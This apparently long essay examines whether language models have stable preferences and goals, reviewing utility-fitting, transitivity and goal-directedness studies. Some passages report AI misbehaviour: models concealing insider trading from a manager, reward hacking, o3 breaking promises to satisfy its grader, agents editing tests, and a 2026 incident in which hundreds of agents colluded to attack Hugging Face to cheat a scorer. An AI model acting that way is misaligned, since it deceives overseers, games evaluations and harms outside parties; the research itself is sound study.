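Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer depends on that reasoning as well as the question, and once the reasoning is written, one answer may be almost certain. Suppose a user offers a model a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. Once the model has written that the gamble is worth $10 on average, it will almost certainly choose the gamble.

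Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this with gambles of that kind. When the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff, and its choice switched sharply where the two averages were equal. Reasoning also made several families of models more likely to obey the four axioms. But Qwen3-4B strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Suppose one bet is on a fair coin and the other is on one of two outcomes whose odds are unknown. Someone who prefers the coin whichever of those outcomes wins can't be maximising expected utility, because they would have to think each outcome was less than 50% likely.

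Gambles with stated payoffs are an easy case because the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer. If someone asks a model whether it would rather write a poem or a proof, the model has to come up with the values as it reasons, and they may differ each time. The uncertainty is then in the reasoning instead of the answer, and Goldstein's cycle could return. Andrews mentions work by Paleka and colleagues that found substantial inconsistencies between related forecasts even in models that reason at length. Reasoning helps most when the model arrives at the same values every time, perhaps because it lists its hypotheses and averages them.

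### When a forecast becomes a policy

Post-training may affect how spread out the probabilities are, though Goldstein says in a footnote that it makes no difference to the argument. Suppose that 60% of the people in the training text choose A over B. In pretraining, the best probability for "A" is 0.6, because that is how often the word comes next. If developers then reward the model more for choosing A than B, training will keep making A more likely. The resulting probability only describes what the model does and is no longer a forecast of what people would write. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a set of probabilities for actions a policy.

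This also works for forecasts. Suppose that events like A happen 21% of the time, and that developers penalise the model by the square of its error, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. The model's average penalty is 0.174 if it always answers 30%, 0.173 if it draws its answer from Goldstein's three hypotheses, and 0.166 if it always answers 21%. Training therefore favours 21%, the average that Goldstein thought a language model couldn't use. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on whether its forecasts came true, the forecasts also became more consistent with one another, although nobody had rewarded consistency.

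Post-training doesn't guarantee coherence. Many methods penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which preserves some of the spread. A model can also be certain of every choice and still have preferences that form a cycle. Developers who use human feedback often train a reward model to give each response a score. Scores can't form a cycle, so this should push the language model towards a ranking. But as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* points out, the combined preferences of the people who gave the feedback may form a cycle, which no reward model can represent. The language model would then learn a ranking that the group as a whole doesn't have.

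### Would people pass?

Goldstein acknowledges that human preferences may sometimes be intransitive too. If a single cycle ruled out having preferences, perhaps nobody would have any. Goldstein therefore considers a more lenient standard: a system has the credences and utilities that best fit its behaviour, as long as they fit well enough. Behaving as coherently as people do might be enough.

Goldstein still sees a difference in how we explain the failures. If an organism maximises its expected utility 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random, maximising expected utility is still the best account of what it does. Psychologists similarly explain human mistakes as the effects of particular biases on someone who otherwise has beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks we can better explain both the successes and the failures of a language model by saying that it follows its token probabilities.

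That explanation is accurate, but Lederman and Mahowald's point about beliefs applies to preferences too. If we hypothesize that a coding agent prefers correcting the function to editing the test, we can predict its choices in files it hasn't seen yet without first computing its token probabilities.

People may also resemble Goldstein's model more than he suggests. Psychologists have long used models in which a person has several transitive orderings and draws on different ones at different times. Wasson and colleagues used one in their test and cite studies in which human choices proved transitive once researchers allowed for this variation. By that standard, Goldstein's four orderings would count as transitive too. It is harder to say whether an agent with several orderings has preferences of its own or is more like a committee. Chawla and colleagues favour the committee description and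 call a language model a "parliament of thoughts".

### Preferences with gaps

An agent might also reject one of the axioms without being irrational. Goldstein mentions prospect theory and risk-weighted expected utility, which give up standard expected utility but keep transitivity. Andrews describes weaker axioms that allow people to prefer known odds to unknown ones. The most contested axiom is completeness.

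Suppose a coding agent can make the date function clearer or faster, and has no preference between the two. If it is indifferent, any small flaw in the clear version would lead it to prefer the fast one. But it might still have no preference between them after someone adds a spelling mistake to the clear version's comments, even though it prefers the clear version without the mistake to the one with it. Its preferences are then incomplete, and it has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

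AI safety researchers have often claimed that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that obeys their axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but their theorem doesn't establish what happens to an agent that violates the axioms.

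One critic replied that a trader can easily supply the missing step. The trader first swaps the clear version for the fast one, since the agent has no preference, and then swaps the fast one for the clear version with the spelling mistake. This leaves the agent with an option it considers worse than the one it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the clear version without the mistake, so it will now refuse the one with the mistake. Sami Petersen also argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses, whereas Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump for completeness.

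The rule requires memory, so it could protect a context agent but not a model that answers each offer in a new conversation. Critics also ask how always refusing the version with the mistake differs from preferring the fast one. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, following the rule creates the missing preference, and the agent's preferences become more complete as it acts. Thornley can reply that the agent refuses because of what it turned down earlier, and would accept the same swap if it had started with the fast version.

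Another participant in the debate suggests that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might behave as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and acted on it throughout. A language model could do nearly the same. Where it had no preference, it would choose its first answer at random, and that answer would stay in its context and constrain later ones. Sampling would then cause incoherence only if the model made a new random choice each time.

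## Do language models show stable preferences when tested?

Researchers measure how often language models contradict themselves by asking them to choose one option from each of thousands of pairs. The results depend heavily on how researchers combine the answers. A large model's choices usually fit one ranking well when averaged over many questions, but in a single set of questions, swapping the order of the options often changes the ranking.

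### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method that later studies have followed or disputed. They collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two events and asked which state of the world it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, a program selected which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose events seemed close in value or had seldom come up.

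They then used a model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It gives each event an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. In each comparison, both utilities take random values around their averages, and the higher one wins. This gives the formula:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so it is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as the number grows. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64, and a horse has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.36. The difference between the averages is 0.5 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model chooses the kayak 69% of the time. If the variances were only 0.16 and 0.09, the square root would be 0.5 and the model would choose the kayak 84%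 of the time. Researchers work backwards from the observed choices to find the averages and variances that fit them best.

Combining the results from both orders of the options cancels out any tendency to pick whichever comes first, but it also hides that tendency. A model that always answers "A" chooses each event half the time, as it would if it were indifferent.

### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. More capable models chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better. In the largest models, the probability that three events formed a cycle was below 1%. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another, perhaps because the models had learned from much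 of the same text.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from these utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This exchange rate comes from curves fitted to the model's choices, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Such curves can turn a slight preference into an extreme exchange rate. If doubling the number of lives adds only 0.2 to the utility, a constant utility gap of 0.66 between two countries produces a rate of ten lives for one. The rate may therefore reflect how little the number of lives affected GPT-4o's choices, as well as any preference between countries.

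### What a good fit shows

A utility function that fits a model's choices well shows that the choices are systematic and that one number per option is enough to predict most of them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 fits of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues used, and each correctly predicted more than 85% of the choices held back from the fitting. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the objection that finding a utility function shows little, because we can always fit one to a set of choices. But no utility function exactly fits a cycle of preferences, and one fitted to random answers would predict new answers no better than chance.

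But the numbers may not measure what the model wants. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models which of two US cities has the larger population. The researchers could give each city a score that predicted the answers, but a high score for New York only means that the model judges the city to be large. A model could similarly rank events by how good most people would consider them. To tell such an estimate from a preference, we would need to know whether the ranking affects what the model does when its choices have consequences.

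A good fit to a fixed list also leaves open how the model will choose when an option changes slightly.

### Changing an option step by step

A model that prefers a generator to a bicycle, and a better generator to the ordinary one, should also prefer the better generator to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle over the better generator, its preferences are cyclic.

Ajayi and colleagues tested this with events from the original list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 change one property of each event to produce three worse versions and three better ones, forming a seven-step ladder with the original. After checking the ladders with GPT-5.5, they kept 100. They compared every step with 30 other statements, using 20 trials for each pair and putting the ladder statement first in half of them. This gave each model 3,000 series of seven win rates, one for each combination of ladder and statement. They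 then counted how many of these series never fell from one step to the next.

They tested 16 configurations, counting a model with and without written reasoning as two. On average, 59.5% of the series never fell. The results for the models they tested both ways were:

| Model | Series that never fell, without reasoning | Series that never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
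| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. The models could also tell which versions were better, choosing the higher step about 97% of the time on average when Ajayi and colleagues gave them a direct choice between two steps of the same ladder.

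The test is strict because a single small dip makes a whole series fail. If the six moves up a ladder were independent, a pass rate of 60% would mean the win rate held steady or rose in about 92% of moves. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge the strictness and report that most series lie close to a curve that never falls. So the models usually respond in the right direction to improvements, but not reliably at each step.

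In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat series also passes. If a model would rather end a recession than receive any generator, all seven win rates are zero and none can fall. Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its series showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder, compared with 87% for the GLM-4.5 base model, which came last on the main measure with 10.1%. So ranking models by the main measure doesn't show which has the most coherent preferences.

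Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least coherent on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models may reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but only four of the 100 ladders were about these subjects.

### Can one ranking with noise explain the choices?

Inconsistent answers might just be random errors by a model that has a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this idea using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the condition requires that:

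probability of A over C ≥ the larger of (probability of A over B) and (probability of B over C)

For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. This is because A and C are further apart than either is from B, so a random error should be less likely to reverse their order. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would violate the condition, even though its majority choices formed no cycle.

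Chawla and colleagues gave their seven open models four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers tested every pair in each set, using four wordings, both orders and random letters as labels. They then measured how far the choices fell short of the condition and compared this with the shortfall expected by chance if each model had a single ranking.

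The shortfall was larger than chance could explain for nearly every combination of model and subject, even when each wording and order was analysed separately. On the car dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points per triple, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities, it was only 0.02 points, so a result can be statistically significant even when the inconsistency is tiny.

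Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, whatever the noise. But their test assumes that the noise is the same for every option, whereas the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows some utilities to fluctuate more than others. Suppose the utilities are:

| Option | Average utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.15 |
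| C | 0.4 | 3.90 |

The formula implies that A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, but A beats C only 62% of the time because C's utility fluctuates so much. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single ranking.

Unequal noise can't explain everything, though. In Thurstone's model with independent noise, the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so majority choices can form a cycle only by chance in a limited number of trials. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. We wouldn't expect this cycle from any version of Thurstone's model with one fixed ranking.

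### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested how five language models rank seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. They gave each model short descriptions of two wrongs, each violating a different principle, and asked which was morally worse. Comparing every pair of principles takes 21 questions. They repeated these questions at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They switched off reasoning and read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so sampling did not affect the results.

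Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking on a lenient test, which only requires the ranking to agree with the likelier answer to each question. Only 8 sets passed a strict test, which also requires each of those answers to have a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 10 of the lenient passes and 6 of the strict ones.

Even 36 passes are far more than chance would produce. If a model answered all 21 questions at random, its answers would fit a ranking in about one set in 416. But an agent with a firm ranking would pass every time.

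Mazeika and colleagues' figure of less than 1% is the share of triples that form a cycle, while the 40% failure rate is the share of whole sets that contain at least one. Each set of seven principles contains 35 triples. If each triple had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, and these chances were independent, about 30% of sets would fail. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and questions, and cycles in the same set aren't independent. Still, it shows that even rare cycles can make many sets fail.

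### Weak and strong preferences

In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham uses Daniel Paleka's distinction between weak and strong preferences. A strong preference holds under reasonable changes in context, wording and framing. A weak preference is a tendency that appears on average over many trials but can flip when the conditions change.

Suppose a coding agent repairs the date function in 70% of runs and edits the test in the other 30%. These rates might be the same whatever order the files are listed in. Or the agent might repair the function in 95% of runs when the function is listed first, and in 45% when the test is listed first. The average is 70% in both cases, but in the second case a user whose software always lists the test first will get an edited test in 55% of runs.

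The order of the descriptions had a large effect on the moral rankings. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which description came first. In 26 of these pairs, the ranking or the pattern of cycles changed. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst violation to the second least serious. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results stayed the same in only three of six comparisons.

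Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models shared a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set of answers. Someone who saw only the averages would think these models shared a firm moral outlook, when each had only weak preferences.

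Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that a model may seem to favour one side of a moral dilemma only because of how the possible answers are ordered and worded. Huang recommends varying the framing systematically, because a model's answer to one version of a question doesn't show what it values.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's utilities separately in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and phrasings, and with long records of software work placed before the questions. The utilities were strongly correlated across these versions, as were GPT-4o mini's. However, the method combines answers from both orders of the options, so these checks can't detect an order effect. The correlations could also stay high even if events of similar value changed rank, because they cover hundreds of very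 different events.

Changing the task itself seems to matter more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five contexts, including writing a news article and writing a video script. The models' preferences shifted substantially from one context to another. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because a new task may give a model a reason to choose differently, while irrelevant software records don't. A reporter and a scriptwriter may reasonably prefer different stories, just as the coding agent should choose differently if the user says that the test is wrong. Reversing the order of two options gives no such reason, so order effects are clearer evidence against a preference than context effects are.

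Nottingham doubts that utility functions are a useful way to think about language models, because so much depends on the exact prompt and settings. I think their usefulness depends on what we want to predict. A company running a thousand copies of the coding agent could use a weak preference to estimate how many will edit the test, if their prompts vary as much as those in the experiment. A weak preference is less useful to someone running a single copy, who needs to know how it will respond to one particular prompt.

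Wasson and colleagues note that the order and wording of moral questions also affect human judgements. They consider it unsettled whether the effects are larger in language models.

### One agent, several characters or none

Chawla and colleagues see a model as a committee of consistent rankings. They estimated how many rankings each model effectively uses, giving less weight to those it uses rarely. For the car dilemmas, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although estimates above four are less reliable.

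They also analysed human answers to the same dilemmas and found about 2.6 rankings. The main one, with a weight of 59%, mostly protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favours doctors and executives, and a third, with 15%, resembles neither. Qwen 3.6 35B, at 2.9, was about as divided as the human participants. But the human figure covers many people, each of whom might have a single consistent ranking, while the figure for Qwen covers one model.

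A model may use more than one ranking without having more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to use several rankings of US cities by population. Two of them put Denver third, almost level with New York, while the main one put it 41st (it is actually 19th). The model seems to be confused about Denver, rather than to have a character with a different outlook. Multiple rankings also don't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas violated strong stochastic transitivity, even though the analysis found only one ranking.

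Asking a model each question in a separate conversation can't always distinguish several consistent characters from no preference at all. A model might play a character that ranks the options A, B, C in half of its conversations, and one that ranks them C, B, A in the other half. Across those conversations, it would choose each option 50% of the time in every comparison, as would a model that chose at random.

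An experimenter could tell them apart by asking all three questions within one conversation and repeating this many times. The model with two characters would never produce a cycle, and only two rankings would appear. The model that flips a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of the conversations. A model that chose at random at first but kept later answers consistent with earlier ones would produce no cycles but eventually show all six possible rankings. The experiments on ladders, jokes and moral principles used a separate conversation for each question, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

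*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes probes that use a model's internal activity to predict which of two tasks it will choose. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, the researchers found a direction in this activity that tracks the model's preferences as they change across prompts and situations. This suggests that at least some of the characters a model plays use the same mechanism to rank options, even when they rank them differently. The preferences could then belong to the character, even though the mechanism is part of the model.

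Grok reversed its answer about physical harm when the descriptions swapped places. Neither a single noisy ranking nor a set of characters explains this, since a character that cared most about physical harm would still do so if it came second. When the order of the options decides the answer, we have no good reason to attribute a preference between them to the model or to any of its characters.

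## Do language models act for goals, or only state them?

A language model can say which of two outcomes it prefers without doing anything to bring that outcome about. A person who prefers an outcome will usually act to get it, for example by working harder when it is at stake. If a model's choices reflect its goals, those goals should affect its work in a similar way.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

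*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people from a particular country. Other outcomes concerned religious groups and political policies. The researchers fitted utilities to some of these choices, and those utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the rest.

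The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better, without seeing the outcomes. They read each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote.

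Across 8,400 pairs, the versions written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

The models could have written better texts that the judges would have recognised as better. When the researchers added a plea to do well, saying that the competition was important, the resulting texts won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. Some of the plea's effect may be due to length, because it made the texts longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones.

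When the prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of the time against entries written when the prompt stated no outcome. A model might reasonably doubt that its essay will save anyone, but the harmful outcomes were no more real than the good ones, so disbelief doesn't easily explain why only the harmful ones had an effect. The researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

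A person or model can also have a preference without working harder for it. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity but do equally good work whichever charity receives the fee, and developers train models to be helpful whatever the task. In a study by Slama and colleagues, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The fitted utilities may therefore help predict what a model will recommend, but they are a poor guide to how hard it will try.

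### Separating effort from ability

Experimenters can also give a model a goal and measure how well its actions serve that goal. The simplest method compares the model's actions with an optimal policy, a rule that gives the best action in every situation. But a model that often departs from this policy may still have the goal and lack the ability to find the best action.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured models' abilities separately from how fully the models used them. They divided tasks involving building blocks into parts, such as estimating a quantity or comparing possible arrangements, and tested models on each part. They then estimated how well a model would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. If the estimated score is 80 but the model scores 60, the shortfall counts as a lack of goal-directedness.

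By this measure, goal-directedness was only weakly related to performance. Several models used their abilities fully on one task but not on others. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt a fallen tower more readily, though the Gemini models were an exception.

The method assumes that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model makes little effort on the short tasks too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score could have been pursuing something else.

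MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that builds on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. It is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness because it assumes that, apart from the influence of the goal, the agent acts as randomly as possible. For a single decision, the goal predicts each action with the probability:

p(action) = e^(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of e^(β × utility) over all actions

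This is the softmax function again. The number β represents how strongly the goal influences the agent. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β increases, the best action becomes almost certain. The measure uses whichever β predicts the agent's behaviour best, and compares the prediction with random guessing among n actions:

goal-directedness = the average of [log₂ p(action taken) − log₂(1 ÷ n)]

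Suppose a coding agent can either repair the date function or edit the test, and repairs the function in 90% of runs. If the proposed goal is a working function, repairing has a utility of 1 and editing has a utility of 0. The best value of β is about 2.2, which gives repairing a probability of 0.9. The score is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.53

An agent that always repaired the function would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0. For a task with several steps, the measure adds up the scores for individual decisions, accounting for what each action makes possible later.

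If the proposed goal is a passing test, the 90% agent scores 0, because both actions make the test pass and the goal gives no reason to expect one over the other. The agent may still want the test to pass, but its choice provides no evidence either way. A high score can also be misleading. An agent that usually edits whichever file comes first would score 0.53 for wanting a working function if the function always came first. The formula therefore works best when experimenters vary the circumstances enough to distinguish a goal from other explanations of the same behavior.

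### Looking inside a model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied a model's circumstances and also examined what happened inside it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, a complete map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made the optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

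Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal's position, because a habit of moving right and down would have failed on many of the altered grids.

The model could also pursue a subgoal. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys help players make progress.

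Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. They used these reconstructions to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it represented. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

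The mistakes may have been less sensible than that figure suggests. Two of the four moves often lead closer to a goal, so a move that is wrong on one grid can easily be right on another by chance. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grids, compared with about 87% on the real ones, so the reconstructions explained its behaviour no better than the real grids did.

The researchers also looked for plans in the model's activity. A probe using activity from just before the model began to reason predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. After the model had reasoned, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but worse at predicting long sequences.

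A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent a different position, but its moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Their results fit the hypothesis that the model uses an internal map to pursue a goal, but the causal evidence is still weak.

### Staying with a goal on long tasks

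Solving a maze takes only a few dozen moves, but a coding task may take hundreds of steps. Over a task that long, an agent may gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats goal persistence as a separate dimension of agency and defines it as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles, by changing strategy when the first approach fails.

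In 2025, Arike and colleagues tested how far agents drift from their goals over extended interactions, and Vending-Bench found that agents failed to behave consistently over long periods. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed that some agents had worked towards a single result for days, so the earlier models' failures don't show that language agents in general can't stay with a goal.

Boddy and Joseph also object that benchmarks for agents tend not to separate agency from intelligence. An agent might stop repairing the date function because it misunderstood an error message, because the harness removed its instructions when shortening the context, or because a comment in a file gave it something else to pursue. Only the last is clearly a change of goal. An experimenter could test for one by repeating the original instruction. An agent that had lost track should return to the repair, while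 an agent with a new goal might continue with its other project.

### Choosing a goal

All these experiments give the model a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own. On each of 144 turns in their game, the player chooses one of six potions to brew, guesses its recipe (a sequence of two or four ingredients) and learns only whether the guess worked. The player then takes a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers ran five models 50 times each and compared them with 175 people, who received no extra reward for learning the recipes.

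People tried nearly all the potions about equally often. On average, they brewed their chosen potion correctly in 40% of turns and answered 64% of the test questions about these potions correctly. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, but their performance fell on the test because they tended to repeat an easy recipe once they had found it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most like the human players and learned almost every recipe, although its results varied much less between runs than people's did between individuals.

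Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. But nobody had asked the models to learn every recipe, and repeating an easy one is sensible if the goal is to succeed as often as possible. GPT-5 and Qwen may therefore have had a different goal from most people, rather than no goal.

The effect of the potions' order in the list is harder to explain in this way. Gemini, Claude and Centaur (a model trained on psychology experiments) favoured the first potion more than people did. Choosing a goal because of its place in a list suggests that the model had little reason to pursue that goal rather than another. GPT-5 showed no such bias, and Qwen favoured later potions. Asking models to reason step by step removed Qwen's bias on average and reduced the fall in Qwen's and GPT-5's test scores,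 but had little effect on most of GPT-5's choices of goal.

### Does success require wanting?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the ability to succeed at long tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same. In his behavioural sense of "want", a system wants a result if it keeps steering back towards it whatever gets in the way. The world is too complicated for anyone to plan a long project completely in advance, so a system that succeeds has to keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles, and in this sense it wants something. Soares does not claim that it must want the result its developers trained it to produce, since it might pursue that result as a means to something else.

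Critics object that a system can succeed even if no part of it wants the result. Suppose a harness prompts a language model before every step for the action most likely to produce a correct date function, then carries out that action. The whole system will get around obstacles, but the model would answer just as readily if prompted for ways to break the function. Changing one line of the prompt can change what the system pursues. A company may work similarly, pursuing a long-term result that few of its employees care about.

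The critics are right that success doesn't show that the model has a goal that would survive a new prompt. But the whole system's behaviour is still organised around producing a correct function, and by the definition used here, that is enough for the system to have a goal while the prompt stays the same. The dispute is partly about whether to look for goals in the model or in the whole system.

Soares's supporters can also argue that answering hard questions is itself a long task. A model that designs a power station has to notice when an approach fails and try another, even if all it does is write the answer. It might then want to find a good design without wanting anyone to build it. Its success at designing power stations doesn't show whether it also has goals beyond the answer.

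### Whose goal is it?

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the experiments so far can't show that a language model has an objective of its own. Someone who reads out a misleading script may leave the listener with a false belief, but the plan to mislead came from the script. Similarly, if a user tells a coding agent to make a test pass, the instruction already explains why the agent works towards that result.

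We can put this in terms of probability. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the agent has its own goal of making tests pass, in addition to its tendency to follow instructions. If it would obey the instruction 95% of the time either way, seeing it obey leaves our estimate at 20%. Now suppose that nobody mentions the test, and that the agent would repair it unprompted 60% of the time if it had the goal and 10% of the time if it didn't. Seeing it repair the test then raises our estimate to 60%:

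(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Even an instructed goal may not explain behaviour in the obvious way. Shkolnikov had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play Alpha, an automated trader that had acted on inside information. A manager then asked whether Alpha had received any. In one version of the experiment, when concealing the tip protected Alpha's gains, telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them more inclined to conceal it, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen.

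The same instruction also increased concealment by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen when concealment would forfeit the gains. A trader pursuing returns should have become more honest in that case. The description of Alpha may have led the models to portray a dishonest trader, whether or not dishonesty increased returns. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models hadn't represented the payoffs reliably.

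Shkolnikov argues more broadly that training and the current input cause everything a language model does, apart from randomness in sampling, so we never need to suppose that it has an objective of its own. This argument seems too strong, because genes, upbringing and present circumstances may also cause everything a person does, and we still consider her goals her own. Shkolnikov replies that even a bacterium has internal states that its environment doesn't fully determine. But a trained model also keeps the same weights from one situation to the next, and they can make it respond differently from another model given the same prompt.

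It is more useful to distinguish goals that come from the prompt from those that come from training. The prompt doesn't explain a tendency that persists across unrelated instructions if the model acts on that tendency even when it conflicts with them. The o3 model that broke explicit promises to satisfy its grader is a possible example.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep separate began communicating, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

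They concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

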